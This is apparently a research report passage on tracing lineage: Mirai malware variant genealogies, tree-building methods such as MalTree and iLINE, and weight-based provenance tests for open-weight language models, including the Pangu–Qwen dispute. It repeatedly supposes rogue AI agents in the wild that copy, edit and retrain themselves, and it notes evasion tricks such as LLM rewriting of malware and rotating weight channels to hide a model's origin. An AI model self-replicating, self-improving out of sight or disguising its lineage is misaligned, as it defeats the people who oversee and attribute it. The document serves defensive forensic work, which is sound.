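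A tool called Deckard broke each function down into its grammatical parts, such as loops and assignments, and counted them. Functions with similar counts were probably copies, even if somebody had renamed the variables. A specimen's parent was the earlier specimen that had supplied most of its reused code. The dates came from GitHub's records. They give the genealogy a direction that Cozzi's trees lack, but if somebody uploads an old program years after writing it, the program may appear to descend from its own copies.

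Li and colleagues found that programming errors are copied along with code. One type of error appeared in 13 of the top 20 specimens that reused code from the Mydoom worm, but in only 7.1% of all C and C++ specimens. Half of the 20 had both this error and a second one, compared with 6.0% overall. Shared errors are good evidence of copying because authors gain nothing from them, whereas two people might independently write the same useful feature. But the researchers already knew that these 20 had reused code, so the result does not show that errors alone can identify a descendant.

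MASCOT leaves out trivial copies, which differ only in variable names, parameters or the description. This prevents near-identical projects from dominating the genealogy, but a minimal re-release of Mirai might differ from the original in little else.

### Signs of human re-release

Strangers can all start from published code, so a tree of their variants should have many separate branches leaving that code. People can also produce a single line of versions, as with the Demon and Rebirth bots. Many separate branches are therefore better evidence that many people used the same source than that humans made the variants.

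Changes to the settings are more informative. Anyone who wants to run their own Mirai botnet has to replace the control server's address, and many also change the name and the key. These edits transfer control of the malware without making it work better. Some are plainly personal. One version of OWARI displayed a Twitter account to follow, and Masuta's login prompt included a joke about Brian Krebs.

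Some malware authors also added exploits, code that uses security flaws, for devices the original could not infect. Others made small edits to avoid detection, such as changing text strings, renaming functions or compressing the file differently. Even well-known compression could be enough. Cozzi found 29 compressed samples that antivirus products did not name consistently, although their code was very close to Gafgyt's. Some of the source code Cozzi collected came with changelogs listing what the authors had changed.

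An AI agent could make any of these edits, including writing a changelog. The evidence that humans made them in Mirai's case comes mainly from forum posts, sales and court cases. Some related bots could upgrade themselves, but this does not mean they improved their own code. Capsaicin, for example, compiled its upgrades on the infected device, presumably from source code its operator had supplied.

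### How many people were behind the variants

Counting variants can greatly exaggerate the number of operators. *Washington Man Sentenced for Role in Developing "Mirai" Successor Botnets* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, 2020) linked Kenneth Schuchman and two associates, known as Vamp and Drake, to the botnets Satori, Okiru, Masuta and Tsunami, also called Fbot, which is distinct from the malware family named Tsunami. All were initially based largely on Mirai's code. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that the group renamed its botnet with almost every improvement, so an analyst who counted names would have mistaken one group for several operators.

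The case also linked Satori to Masuta, which a shared encryption key could not have done because Satori was the only variant in Liu and Wang's collection with a different encryption method. They had left it out of their study. But the prosecution does not show that the group ran every copy of Masuta. Liu and Wang had found 53 control servers in Masuta's largest branch, and the announcement named botnets, not individual samples or servers.

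Even within the group, writing the code and using it were separate jobs. According to prosecutors, Vamp wrote the code, Drake handled sales and Schuchman obtained exploits (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). The group mainly sold access to its botnets, so a customer could launch an attack without helping to develop the malware. Sophos' *Satori IoT botnet author sentenced to 13 months in prison* adds that Schuchman's partners were sometimes also his competitors and targets, so treating the three as a single operator is also a simplification.

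Shared servers are often better evidence than shared code, but they can also have more than one explanation. Liu and Wang found OWARI samples that used 12 different control servers but downloaded files from the same address. The samples are consistent with one group running all 12 servers. They are also consistent with the malware's author hiding the download commands in code that other people then used, which would mean up to 12 operators and one author with secret access to their bots.

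A bot also contains only part of the system. Mirai bots find vulnerable devices, but a separate server called a loader breaks in and installs the malware. *Devils in the Clouds* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied loaders by recording the commands they sent to honeypots in late 2021. It identified eight loader families. Three of them, including the original Mirai loader, closely resembled one another, and the other five had simplified, rebuilt or replaced parts of the original. The paper concluded that loaders evolve independently of the bots they install. Two operators with identical bots might therefore have different loaders, and an analyst who had only the bots would miss the difference.

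Investigators do not always identify the operator. The malware used against Dyn clearly came from Mirai, and by 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency had a principal suspect. The agency brought no charges because it had too little evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and the suspect had encrypted all his devices.

The operator of x86 is also unknown. Jeon and colleagues inferred that an unrelated attacker was using the Rebirth source code in 2025, which is plausible because Self-Rep-NeTiS had announced the sale of all of it in November 2022. They also pointed to a Chinese-language page on the control server, but this was a generic error message that probably came with the server software, so it is weak evidence of who the operator was.

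Arresting an author may not stop new versions from appearing. Schuchman continued to create and run a botnet after the FBI interviewed him and a court restricted his activities. Mirai's original authors were sentenced in September 2018, but loaders based on their code were still attacking honeypots more than three years later. If new versions of an AI agent keep appearing after its author's arrest, this will not show that the agents are making them, because anyone with a copy of the code could be responsible.

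## MalTree: checking a malware family tree against dates

Cozzi's Mirai trees had no root, so nobody could check whether they put the samples in the right order. Amalan and colleagues addressed this with MalTree, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They built trees from 103,883 malware samples in 538 families, then compared the order of the samples with the dates when people first submitted them to VirusTotal. The best tree agreed with the dates 87.1% of the time. The researchers put the chance level at about 50%, but their results suggest it may be much higher.

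### From memory dumps to trees

Amalan and colleagues ran each sample in a virtual machine and copied the contents of its memory, because even a packed program usually has to unpack its code there to run. The researchers then made three embeddings of each sample:

| Embedding | What it describes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Byte frequencies, text strings, imported functions and other features of the code in memory | 3,512 numbers |
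| Behavioral | Files, processes, network connections and other activity during a test run | 1,000 numbers |
| Image | The memory dump as a picture, with three bytes setting the colour of each pixel | 2,048 numbers |

A text model from OpenAI produced the behavioral embedding and most of the structural one. The researchers trained an image-recognition network to recognise malware families, then used it to produce the third embedding.

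A small neural network, trained to name each sample's family, reduced the combined 6,560 numbers to 1,000. Its last layer, which gave the family name, was discarded after training, and the output of the layer before it became the sample's shorter embedding. UPGMA took 11 hours to build a tree from the distances between these embeddings, and neighbor-joining took three days.

UPGMA produces a rooted tree, but neighbor-joining doesn't, so the researchers tried three ways of rooting the neighbor-joining tree: an arbitrary root, midpoint rooting and outgroup rooting. They had no sample known to be a distant relative of all the others, so they used the sample with the earliest VirusTotal date as the outgroup.

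### What the 87% measures

The test assumes that if two samples share a recent ancestor, the one that has changed less from that ancestor is older. For each sample, Amalan and colleagues found the inner node directly above it and compared pairs of samples below that node. A pair counted as consistent if the sample on the shorter branch had the earlier submission date. The score is the percentage of consistent pairs.

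| Tree | Root | Score by year | Score by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor-joining | Arbitrary | 81.1% | 79.3% |
| Neighbor-joining | Earliest sample | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Neighbor-joining | Midpoint | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| UPGMA | Its own | 86.0% | 56.9% |
| UPGMA | Earliest sample | 60.1% | 55.3% |
| UPGMA | Midpoint | 56.2% | 50.7% |

A chance level of 50% would be right if the two samples in every pair had different dates and different branch lengths. But UPGMA places all the samples below a node at the same distance from it, so neither branch is shorter. Under the published rule, UPGMA with its own root should therefore score close to zero, not 86.0%.

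The monthly scores do not fit the rule either. Two samples in the right order by year are also in the right order by month, so a tree's monthly score should be at least as high as its yearly one, but all six monthly scores are lower.

The scoring program may have counted some ties as correct. Suppose 70% of the pairs come from the same year and the program counts them all as correct. Guessing would get half of the other 30% right, so the chance level would be 85%. Fewer pairs share a month than a year, so this would explain why UPGMA did so well by year and so badly by month. If neighbor-joining had the same chance levels, its 87.1% by year would be hardly better than guessing, but its 85.3% by month would still be good evidence that the tree reflects time. However, the two trees' scores are based on different pairs, so their chance levels may differ.

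Amalan and colleagues could find the real chance level by shuffling the dates many times and scoring the same tree against each shuffled set. They do not report such a test.

The choice of root changed neighbor-joining's score by 24 percentage points, which is also hard to explain. Moving the root changes the direction of descent only between its old and new positions, so it should barely affect comparisons between close siblings. The reason may be that the published pseudocode appears to compare all the samples below a node, however distantly related. When the earliest sample is the outgroup, the node above it is the root, and every other sample is also below the root. The comparison would then include all 5.4 billion possible pairs, most of them from different families. The researchers defend their assumption only for siblings, which often share an author and so probably change at similar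 rates.

### Dates that may have influenced the tree

The researchers chose the outgroup using the same VirusTotal dates they used to score the tree. Without that outgroup, neighbor-joining scored 81.1% with an arbitrary root and 63.1% with a midpoint root.

Training on family labels may have helped too. Amalan and colleagues reply that VirusTotal's dates are independent of the labels, and that if the embeddings captured only the family, the order within each family would be close to random. This is a good argument for pairs within a family, but the published score covers all pairs. Between families, the label is informative about the date. SmokeLoader has been active since 2011, for example, while nobody could have submitted a Mirai sample before 2016. A separate score for pairs within families would be a better test.

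Some dates may even have gone directly into the embeddings, since the structural features include timestamps and version numbers from file headers. The researchers considered creation dates too unreliable for the test because some samples were dated 1970, though their families appeared after 2010. But if many of the other dates are roughly right, the timestamps alone would have made samples from the same period look more alike.

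First submission dates don't always match creation dates, as *Malware Evolution* (Amalan, 2024), the master's thesis behind MalTree, had already documented. Random submission delays would normally lower the score, so they are unlikely to explain the 87.1%, but they can reverse the order of any particular pair.

A branch can also be short because the program changed little, rather than because it is old. In the earlier four-harness example, harnesses A and B split from the same ancestor, but B changed six times as much. MalTree would date A before B even if A came out a year later. Amalan and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when siblings change at very different rates.

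MalTree's main robustness check removed 5,385 samples that were unusually far from the rest of their families. This raised the score only from 87.1% to 88.5%, so the result does not depend on discarding them. The check does not show how the program scored ties or whether dates influenced the embeddings.

### Families that change at different rates

Amalan and colleagues also measured how fast each family changed. For pairs of samples from different years, they divided the distance between the embeddings by the number of years between the samples. The highest rates for Bashlite and Syslogk were more than ten times those of some other families. The researchers concluded that malware does not change at the constant rate that UPGMA assumes.

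That conclusion is plausible, but the tenfold figure is less certain. A family's highest rate comes from a single pair, so one mislabeled sample can determine it. Large families also have more pairs that might produce an extreme value. In addition, the two samples in a pair may not be ancestor and descendant. Suppose a family has two old branches that are 8 units apart and no longer changing. If an analyst catches a sample from one branch in 2018 and a sample from the other in 2019, the family will appear to have changed by 8 units in a year.

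A second check partly addresses this problem. For 272 families, the researchers compared the change between years with the spread of samples within a year. The families that changed fastest in one type of embedding also tended to change fastest in the others. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90 between the image and structural embeddings and 0.75 between the structural and behavioral ones. This agreement supports the ranking of families by speed, though not the size of the differences.

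Bashlite was among the fastest-changing families in the collection even though people wrote its variants, so rapid change would be weak evidence that AI agents were modifying themselves.

### Similar programs with separate origins

Dates can test only the order of samples, not whether one descends from another. Two unrelated programs from 2015 and 2020 would count as a consistent pair if the older one had the shorter branch. Amalan and colleagues therefore also checked links between families against published investigations.

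MalTree found support for five of Mirai's eight links. Okiru, a known Mirai variant, had a similarity of 0.82 with Mirai in the names of its imported and exported functions. This evidence is fairly independent of the embeddings, although they also used some information about these functions. For another variant, MooBot, the similarity was only 0.04 because its author had compiled it with different libraries. But MooBot still contained 14 of Mirai's 37 characteristic functions, including all the attack functions. These few distinctive names were better evidence of descent than the overall similarity.

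Bashlite shared Mirai's functions for scanning and killing rival programs, but had none of its attack functions. The researchers explain that Mirai's scanning code came from Bashlite. Their graph nevertheless shows Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai, and that link is the strongest in the graph.

The way the graph was drawn makes the direction of its links doubtful in general. Each link was supposed to run from the earlier-diverging family to the later one, and each family was supposed to keep only its strongest outgoing link. Under these rules, Mirai could have had at most one descendant.

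In other cases, MalTree grouped malware by what it did. Wizard Spider, a criminal group, ran TrickBot, BazarBackdoor, Conti and Diavol, which had extensive code in common. MalTree linked the first three to Mirai, and it linked Diavol to Kwampirs, an unrelated program used against healthcare organisations. SmokeLoader's links were mostly to malware it had installed on victims' computers, not to its relatives. The strength of a link did not reveal these errors. Lower values mean stronger links, and the false link between Diavol and Kwampirs had a value of 3.7, compared with 9.6 for Mirai and Bashlite.

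Amalan and colleagues acknowledge that their method connects every family to the others and that they have no principled threshold for rejecting a link. An analyst who put a hundred unrelated AI agents into MalTree would still get a single tree, probably with the agents grouped by task.

### Tests with known answers

Other researchers have tested their methods on programs whose history they already knew. In *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference*, Jang, Woo and Brumley (2013) built iLINE to reconstruct lineages and iEVAL to score them. They tested iLINE on 1,777 versions of harmless programs and 114 malware samples with known lineages from a US military research programme.

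iLINE chooses the smallest and simplest version as the root, since programs tend to grow. It measures the distance between two versions by counting the code features that only one of them has, and repeatedly adds the closest remaining version. If a version contains features that its parent lacks but another earlier version has, iLINE can give it a second parent.

When each version had only one successor, iLINE correctly ordered 95.8% of pairs of harmless programs and 97.8% of malware pairs. When lines could split and merge, these figures fell to 84.0% and 72.0%. The 72.0% figure comes from only two malware families, with 30 samples in total. With the true dates, iLINE's accuracy on these two families rose to between 86% and 92%.

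Choosing the wrong first version as the root could make much of the inferred lineage wrong. iLINE did this for the file-transfer program FileZilla and got only 51.6% of pairs right. With the correct root, it got 99.8%.

iLINE also had trouble when developers undid earlier changes. It placed the 53rd of 124 versions of memcached, a data-storage program, at the very end, which put 70 pairs in the wrong order. Jang and colleagues corrected this by looking for unusually large jumps between neighbouring versions. An agent that reverses a failed edit to its own prompt could cause the same kind of error.

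iEVAL can check parent links as well as order, which MalTree's dates cannot. Suppose versions A, B and C appeared in that order. C might descend from B or directly from A, and the dates fit both histories. For this reason, Jang and colleagues recommend reporting two measures, the number of pairs in the wrong order and the number of links that someone would have to delete to make the inferred and true histories match.

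When no real history is available, researchers can generate an artificial one. They start with a program and create descendants by mutating its code or gradually adding features, recording every step. In such a test of two tree-building systems, accuracy varied widely between artificial histories and depended on how the programs had evolved. A system that does well on one malware family may therefore do poorly on another.

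### Packed and rewritten malware

Many different files can contain the same version of a program, because malware authors repeatedly pack it to avoid detection. In *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017) tried to identify the versions before working out how they were related. They unpacked each sample, gave every function a fingerprint based on its instructions, and treated samples with the same set of functions as one version.

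This reduced 7,793 samples from ten malware families to 293 versions. The 1,354 samples of one family, Sytro, came from only six versions. MalTree makes every file a separate leaf, so some of its pairs may be repacked copies of one version. Any difference between the branch lengths of two such copies would not reflect the malware's development.

Ul Haq and colleagues had no known history for the ten malware families, so they tested the method on 13 open-source programs. On average, it put 95% of pairs in the right order without using dates. But 12 of the programs had developed in one or two straight lines. On Notepad++, the only one with branches that split and merged, the method scored 64%, compared with 76% for their own version of iLINE's branching method.

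Unpacking was also incomplete. The researchers packed 21 programs with up to 18 different tools and found that all the original code appeared in memory, but their software identified only 69% of the original functions on average. This was mainly because it missed where the others began. Of the functions it recovered, 27% were not part of the original program, and most of these belonged to the packing tool. Some packers avoid unpacking altogether by translating the program into instructions for a built-in interpreter, and the method could not handle these.

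Language models have created a harder problem because they can rewrite the program itself. *Tracing the bloodline of LLM-driven polymorphic malware* (Jeon, Lim and Hur, October 2026) describes GHOST, a system that uses a language model to change the algorithms and functions in Mirai-type malware, then rebuilds the program and checks that it still works. GHOST succeeded 95% of the time, and its variants had too little code in common for analysts to link them by shared functions.

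The rewriting left traces that differed from model to model, such as a particular way of dividing code into functions. The researchers could use these traces to group samples that otherwise looked unrelated. But two criminals who use the same model would leave similar traces, so the traces are evidence of which model rewrote the code, not of who released it or what it descends from.

### Repeating the tests on AI agents

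The test on open-source software would be the easiest to repeat, because many harnesses have public histories that record each change and the version it was based on. Researchers could remove the dates and version numbers, reconstruct the lineage from the code, and compare the result with the record. They should include projects with many branches, because both iLINE and the method of Ul Haq and colleagues did worse on those. iLINE's rule for choosing the root may not work for agent files, since an agent that summarises its own instructions makes them shorter.

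Researchers could also create artificial histories by letting agents copy and edit themselves in a laboratory while recording every change. They would then know the true parent of every copy, but the results would apply only to agents that change in similar ways.

MalTree's comparison with dates would be harder to repeat for AI agents because it would require a large archive of captured agents, with the date each was first seen. The release dates of an agent's parts are a poor substitute because the parts can differ in age. Researchers would also have to keep all dates out of the features used to build the tree, including the timestamps in an agent's memory files.

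Even then, these tests would not show whether an analyst can recognise self-improvement. iLINE and the method of Ul Haq and colleagues were tested against known histories of code written by human developers, and MalTree's dates do not record who made a change, so none of the three studies gives an error rate for distinguishing an agent's edits from a person's. Measuring that rate would require a collection of agent versions with reliable records of who made each change, including cases where people and agents made similar edits.

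## Open-weight models: tracing descent through the weights

An unaltered copy of a public model is easy to identify by its hash, a short string calculated from all the bytes in a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so an investigator who recovers weights from a seized disk can compare their hash with those of public models and, if one matches, name the model within minutes.

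If none matches, the hash can't help find a relative, because changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes it. So does quantising a model (storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). People routinely do both, and both keep most of the model's structure.

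Weights are easier to compare than malware in one respect. A fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as its parent, so each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other.

### Building a tree with a direction

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used this to build MoTHer, a method that reconstructs which model came from which. It has three steps:

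1. **Measure distance.** MoTHer calculates the distance between the matching weights in each layer of two models and averages it over the layers. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so a parent and child should be close.
2. **Estimate direction.** Distance is the same both ways, so MoTHer also calculates each model's kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are far from the average. It is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the square of their variance. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rose during broad training on general data and fell during fine-tuning on a narrow task. A fine-tuned model should therefore have a lower kurtosis than its parent.
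3. **Join the models.** The cost of a link is the distance, plus a penalty if the kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. An algorithm then finds the directed tree with the lowest total cost.

Suppose models P, Q and R have a kurtosis of 5, 4 and 3. P and Q are 2 units apart, as are Q and R, while P and R are 3 apart. If the penalty is 0.5, the history P → Q → R has a total of 4. Making Q the parent of both P and R gives 4.5, and R → Q → P gives 5, so MoTHer selects P → Q → R, which has the lowest total. But if the investigator wrongly specifies that the training was broad, the penalties switch and MoTHer selects R → Q → P.

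When Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they had to specify that the later versions had received broad training. MoTHer then identified three of the four links correctly. An investigator with a captured model may not know what kind of training it received.

Most of the tests used image-recognition models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Each collection had 105 models in five separate trees, and a link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right. MoTHer got 94% of links right when fine-tuning had changed all the weights. It got 96% to 100% right with LoRA, a common alternative that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. For a mixture of the two, the paper gives both 83% and 90%.

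MoTHer also worked well on models that had been pruned or quantised. Pruning removes weights, usually the smallest, so that a model takes less computation to run. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered MoTHer's accuracy only from 89% to 85%. With 99% removed, accuracy was still 68%, compared with about 5% for guessing. Quantising half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

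These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than a real investigation. Every parent was in the collection, and the researchers told the software how many trees to look for. Like Cozzi's Mirai trees, MoTHer's contain no inferred ancestors, so if a parent is missing, the method has to place its child elsewhere. The tests also did not include language models.

### Testing whether two models are related

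MalTree had no principled threshold for rejecting a false link between malware families. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) provides one for language models. Its method, MDIR, estimates how likely a match would be if two models had started from unrelated random weights.

A language model's embedding matrix represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, one for each of the model's internal channels. Rotating all the channels together throughout the model doesn't change its outputs, so training tends not to change their orientation. Descendants therefore tend to keep the random orientation their ancestor started with.

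MDIR takes the tokens that both models have in common and calculates the rotation that best aligns one embedding matrix with the other. It then looks for the reordering of channels closest to that rotation, in case somebody has shuffled them. The sum of the rotation's entries at the matched positions is a score, c. For identical models, c equals the number of channels, n. The probability of such a score by chance is approximately

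p ≤ n! × exp(−c² ÷ 2)

where n! is the number of possible orders, included because MDIR has picked the best one.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. They deleted its embedding matrix and trained a new one with a different vocabulary, starting the remaining weights from their original values. The model has 896 channels, so the formula gives a probability below 1 only if c exceeds about 102. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, so MDIR found no significant match. After 12 billion tokens, the new embeddings had taken on the orientation of the old weights, which raised c to 325.9 and lowered p to about 10 to the power of −20,806.

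On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins, MDIR classified every pair correctly. It also detected the known relationships among 25 further models, including pruned ones. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, is a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and MDIR traced each of the smaller model's 16 layers to its source layer in the larger one. It found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which different companies developed independently.

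A tiny p-value makes coincidence implausible, but it does not prove that somebody copied a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two datasets and two random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's starting weights). The models matched only when they shared a seed, regardless of their training data. Two developers who happened to use the same software, architecture and seed might therefore produce models that appear related.

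Hiding a relationship by adding noise is difficult. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights, the models' scores on a knowledge test fell almost to chance, yet MDIR's score stayed above 99% of its maximum. Rotating the channels is a better disguise because it does not affect the outputs. MDIR can undo a simple reordering, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that it might miss some other transformations.

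MDIR also cannot build a family tree. Zhang and Goldstein say that if models A, B and C are related, they cannot yet determine whether C is closer to A or to B, or what the last common ancestor of A and B looked like. An investigator could use MDIR to decide which models belong together and MoTHer to propose an order of descent, but only if the models have the same architecture.

### Measuring how much a model has changed

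*Who Built This Model* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) develops two scores based on singular values. A weight matrix can be broken into separate directions, and each singular value is the strength of one direction.

Their first score, Trace, uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, which measures the overall size of its weights. Chen and colleagues calculated this value for each layer and checked whether it rose and fell at the same layers in two models. On average, pairs of unrelated models scored 0.311 and pairs of different-sized models from the same series scored 0.650. All pairs that shared a base model scored at least 0.997.

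Trace therefore recognises fine-tuned copies well, but so did the older methods in the comparison. Its advantage was in distinguishing models in the same series from unrelated models, but these results are less secure. Adding noise that Chen and colleagues considered too small to impair the models cut the score for the pair Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029. Two other same-series pairs also had large drops, yet Chen and colleagues call Trace stable under noise.

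The second score, subspace alignment, measures how far the strongest directions in each matrix have turned, focusing on the directions and layers that moved most. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a 52,000-example dataset, its alignment with the original was 0.976. With the whole dataset, alignment fell to 0.889. More training data produced more change, so in this test the score worked somewhat like branch length.

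However, weights can also change a great deal without any training:

| Change to the model | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Quantising to 8 bits per weight | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Quantising to 4 bits per weight | 1.000 | 0.357 |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| Merging two fine-tuned versions | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs | 0.999 | 0.401 |

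The first row is for a Llama model and the rest are mainly for Qwen models, so small differences mean little. But quantising to 4 bits changed the direction of the weights far more than training on 52,000 examples did. If an analyst treated alignment as a measure of training, a compressed copy of a public model would look heavily retrained. It would be fairer to compress the suspected parent in the same way before comparing the two.

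### Models with more than one source

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. A merged model has several parents, so it does not fit in a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) excludes merged models from its query-based method for this reason.

In a small test, Horwitz and colleagues tried to identify both parents of a merged model from its weights. They averaged each pair of three unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results, and compared them with groups of models fine-tuned from each original. They identified both parents every time. In one case, the merged model had a similarity of 0.976 with one parent, 0.192 with the other, and −0.001 with the unrelated model.

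The task is harder when the parent models are closely related. Chen and colleagues merged two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The merged model had an alignment of 0.978 with one parent, 0.972 with the other and 0.965 with the original base model. These differences are so small that an analyst who did not know the model's history could easily mistake it for an ordinary fine-tuned one.

Distillation leaves even less evidence of a second source. The last row of the table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the Qwen model whose weights it started from, and Trace shows the relationship clearly. But the distilled model's training examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that contributed text instead of weights. Comparing weights can identify the starting model but not the model that generated the training examples.

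### What people change on Hugging Face

Investigators need known models to compare with a captured one. The largest public collection is Hugging Face, a website where people share models and can state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these statements to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree, for IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 models over five generations. The original model had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

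These trees are only as reliable as the statements they are built from. Horwitz and colleagues examined over 800,000 Hugging Face models and found that about 60% had no documentation, or none useful for tracing their origin. Even the informative pages often named the original base model but not the immediate parent.

Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions rather than their weights. They found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. They had expected the opposite, because random changes should make two siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. The result suggests that people tend to make the same changes.

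The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes against the terms of the original. The stated task changed in 23% of pairs. Fine-tuned models listed fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their documentation was about half as long.

Siblings may look alike partly because the same tool wrote their documentation. About 30% of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". By contrast, when Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an image model in the same way but with different random seeds, each copy's weights were closer to its parent's than to its siblings'. A tree based on descriptions could therefore group the siblings correctly but exaggerate their distance from the parent.

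The Hugging Face trends also show that a population can change in a consistent direction without improving itself. A more permissive licence does not make a model more capable, and the people who upload models choose what to write about them. If many captured agents had changed in the same way, the reason might be that their owners used the same tools or had similar needs.

### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

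A public dispute over weight comparison began in July 2025. Huawei had released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token. A developer can make such a model by upcycling, which means copying a smaller model's weights into the larger one and continuing to train. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei made Pangu this way.

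Yoon and colleagues' evidence was a fingerprint based on the distribution of the models' weights. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, which control how it combines information from different tokens. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix and checked whether it rose and fell at the same layers in both models. The correlations for the four types of matrix ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

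Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the company's Noah's Ark Lab said that the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The claim about the chips may be true, but it does not settle the dispute, because Huawei could have used those chips to train either a new model or an upcycled one.

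zhangxinyue (2025) reported another piece of evidence, a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei said that it had used open-source code and, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, that it had marked and licensed all such components properly. The notice is good evidence of copied code, but the weights could still have a separate origin.

The correlation of 0.927 is weaker statistical evidence than it sounds. Chen and colleagues calculated parameter-distribution scores for 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five scored higher than the pair Pangu and Qwen. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B had the highest score, 0.956. If these scores are comparable, a correlation of 0.927 is not unusual enough to show copying.

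They may not be comparable, though. The 27 unrelated pairs averaged 0.74, which is above the range that Yoon and colleagues gave for most of their pairs. The scores also conflict with Trace. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Mistral-7B, the parameter-distribution score was 0.93 and the Trace score was 0.17. The two methods should nearly agree on the attention matrices, because when weights average about zero, a matrix's standard deviation is proportional to the overall size of its weights. Trace also includes three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, but if both scores are simple averages, those matrices would need an average correlation of −0.84 to explain the gap. It seems more likely that Chen and colleagues calculated the parameter-distribution score differently from its inventors.

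Comparisons with known descendants also leave it unclear whether Pangu was upcycled from another model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, every fine-tuned model scored at least 0.997 with its base, well above Pangu's 0.927. But Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and upcycling followed by that much training could change a model far more than ordinary fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues pointed to Qwen1.5-MoE, a documented case of upcycling, whose attention pattern still strongly resembled its parent's. This shows that the fingerprint can survive upcycling, but it does not show that a model with a similar fingerprint must have been upcycled.

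HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* concedes that one or two similarities could be coincidences, but argues that Pangu has too many for that. It also reports similar patterns in the feed-forward matrices and several smaller components. These additional similarities strengthen the case, but by less than their number suggests, because the components come from the same training run and a similar design or training recipe could affect several of them at once.

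A comparison of the weights themselves would be more convincing, because two models trained with similar recipes should not end up with the same random orientation. MDIR can compare them even though Pangu and Qwen have different vocabularies. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among their 25 additional models but described its origin as unclear. The public evidence justifies suspicion about Pangu's weights but does not establish where they came from.

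### What the weights of a wild agent would reveal

Suppose investigators capture an agent that has become much better at breaking into networks since it was last seen. If its weights have the same hash as a public model, neither the agent nor anyone else has trained them since that model's release. The improvement must have another cause, such as a switch to a newer public model, a better harness or an easier target.

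The investigators would also need to look for a LoRA adapter, a small file of additional weights that the software loads alongside the main model. An agent with limited computing power could probably train an adapter more easily than the whole model. The main file would keep its public hash even though the adapter changed the agent's behavior.

If the weights match no public file, MDIR or Trace could identify the most closely related public models. The investigators should then try to reproduce the weights by quantising, pruning or merging those models with common tools. An exact match would show that the weights had changed without further training. The investigators should also check public fine-tuned versions, since an agent can download one as easily as a person can.

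Weights that pass all these checks are good evidence of training, but they do not record who ordered it. A criminal and an agent could run the same training program on the same data and produce identical files. To tell which of the two was responsible, investigators would need evidence from outside the weights, such as command logs, the agent's notes or the account that paid for the computing power.

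Several captures would help, but even if each model descended from the one before, they could still be one developer's releases, as with the Demon and Rebirth bots. If copies on different machines had each learned from files found only on their own machine, a central developer would be less likely to have trained them all, although a person could have written a program that made every copy learn from its local files.

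Regardless of who ordered the training, it would count as an improvement only if the new weights outperformed the old ones on the same tasks, with the same harness and agent files.

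## Models that can only be queried: tracing descent through outputs

When a model runs on somebody else's server, an investigator cannot compare its weights and has only its outputs as evidence. Some interfaces return only the text of a reply. Others also return token probabilities, so the investigator can supply a question and an answer and learn how likely the model was to produce each token of that answer. Probabilities reveal more than replies because the investigator can test any text, including text the model would almost never write by itself. Anyone who has the full weights can run the model and get both replies and probabilities.

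Most methods for tracing descent through outputs need only the models' replies. They assume that fine-tuning preserves most of a model's response patterns, so a fine-tuned model's replies should be more like its parent's than like an unrelated model's.

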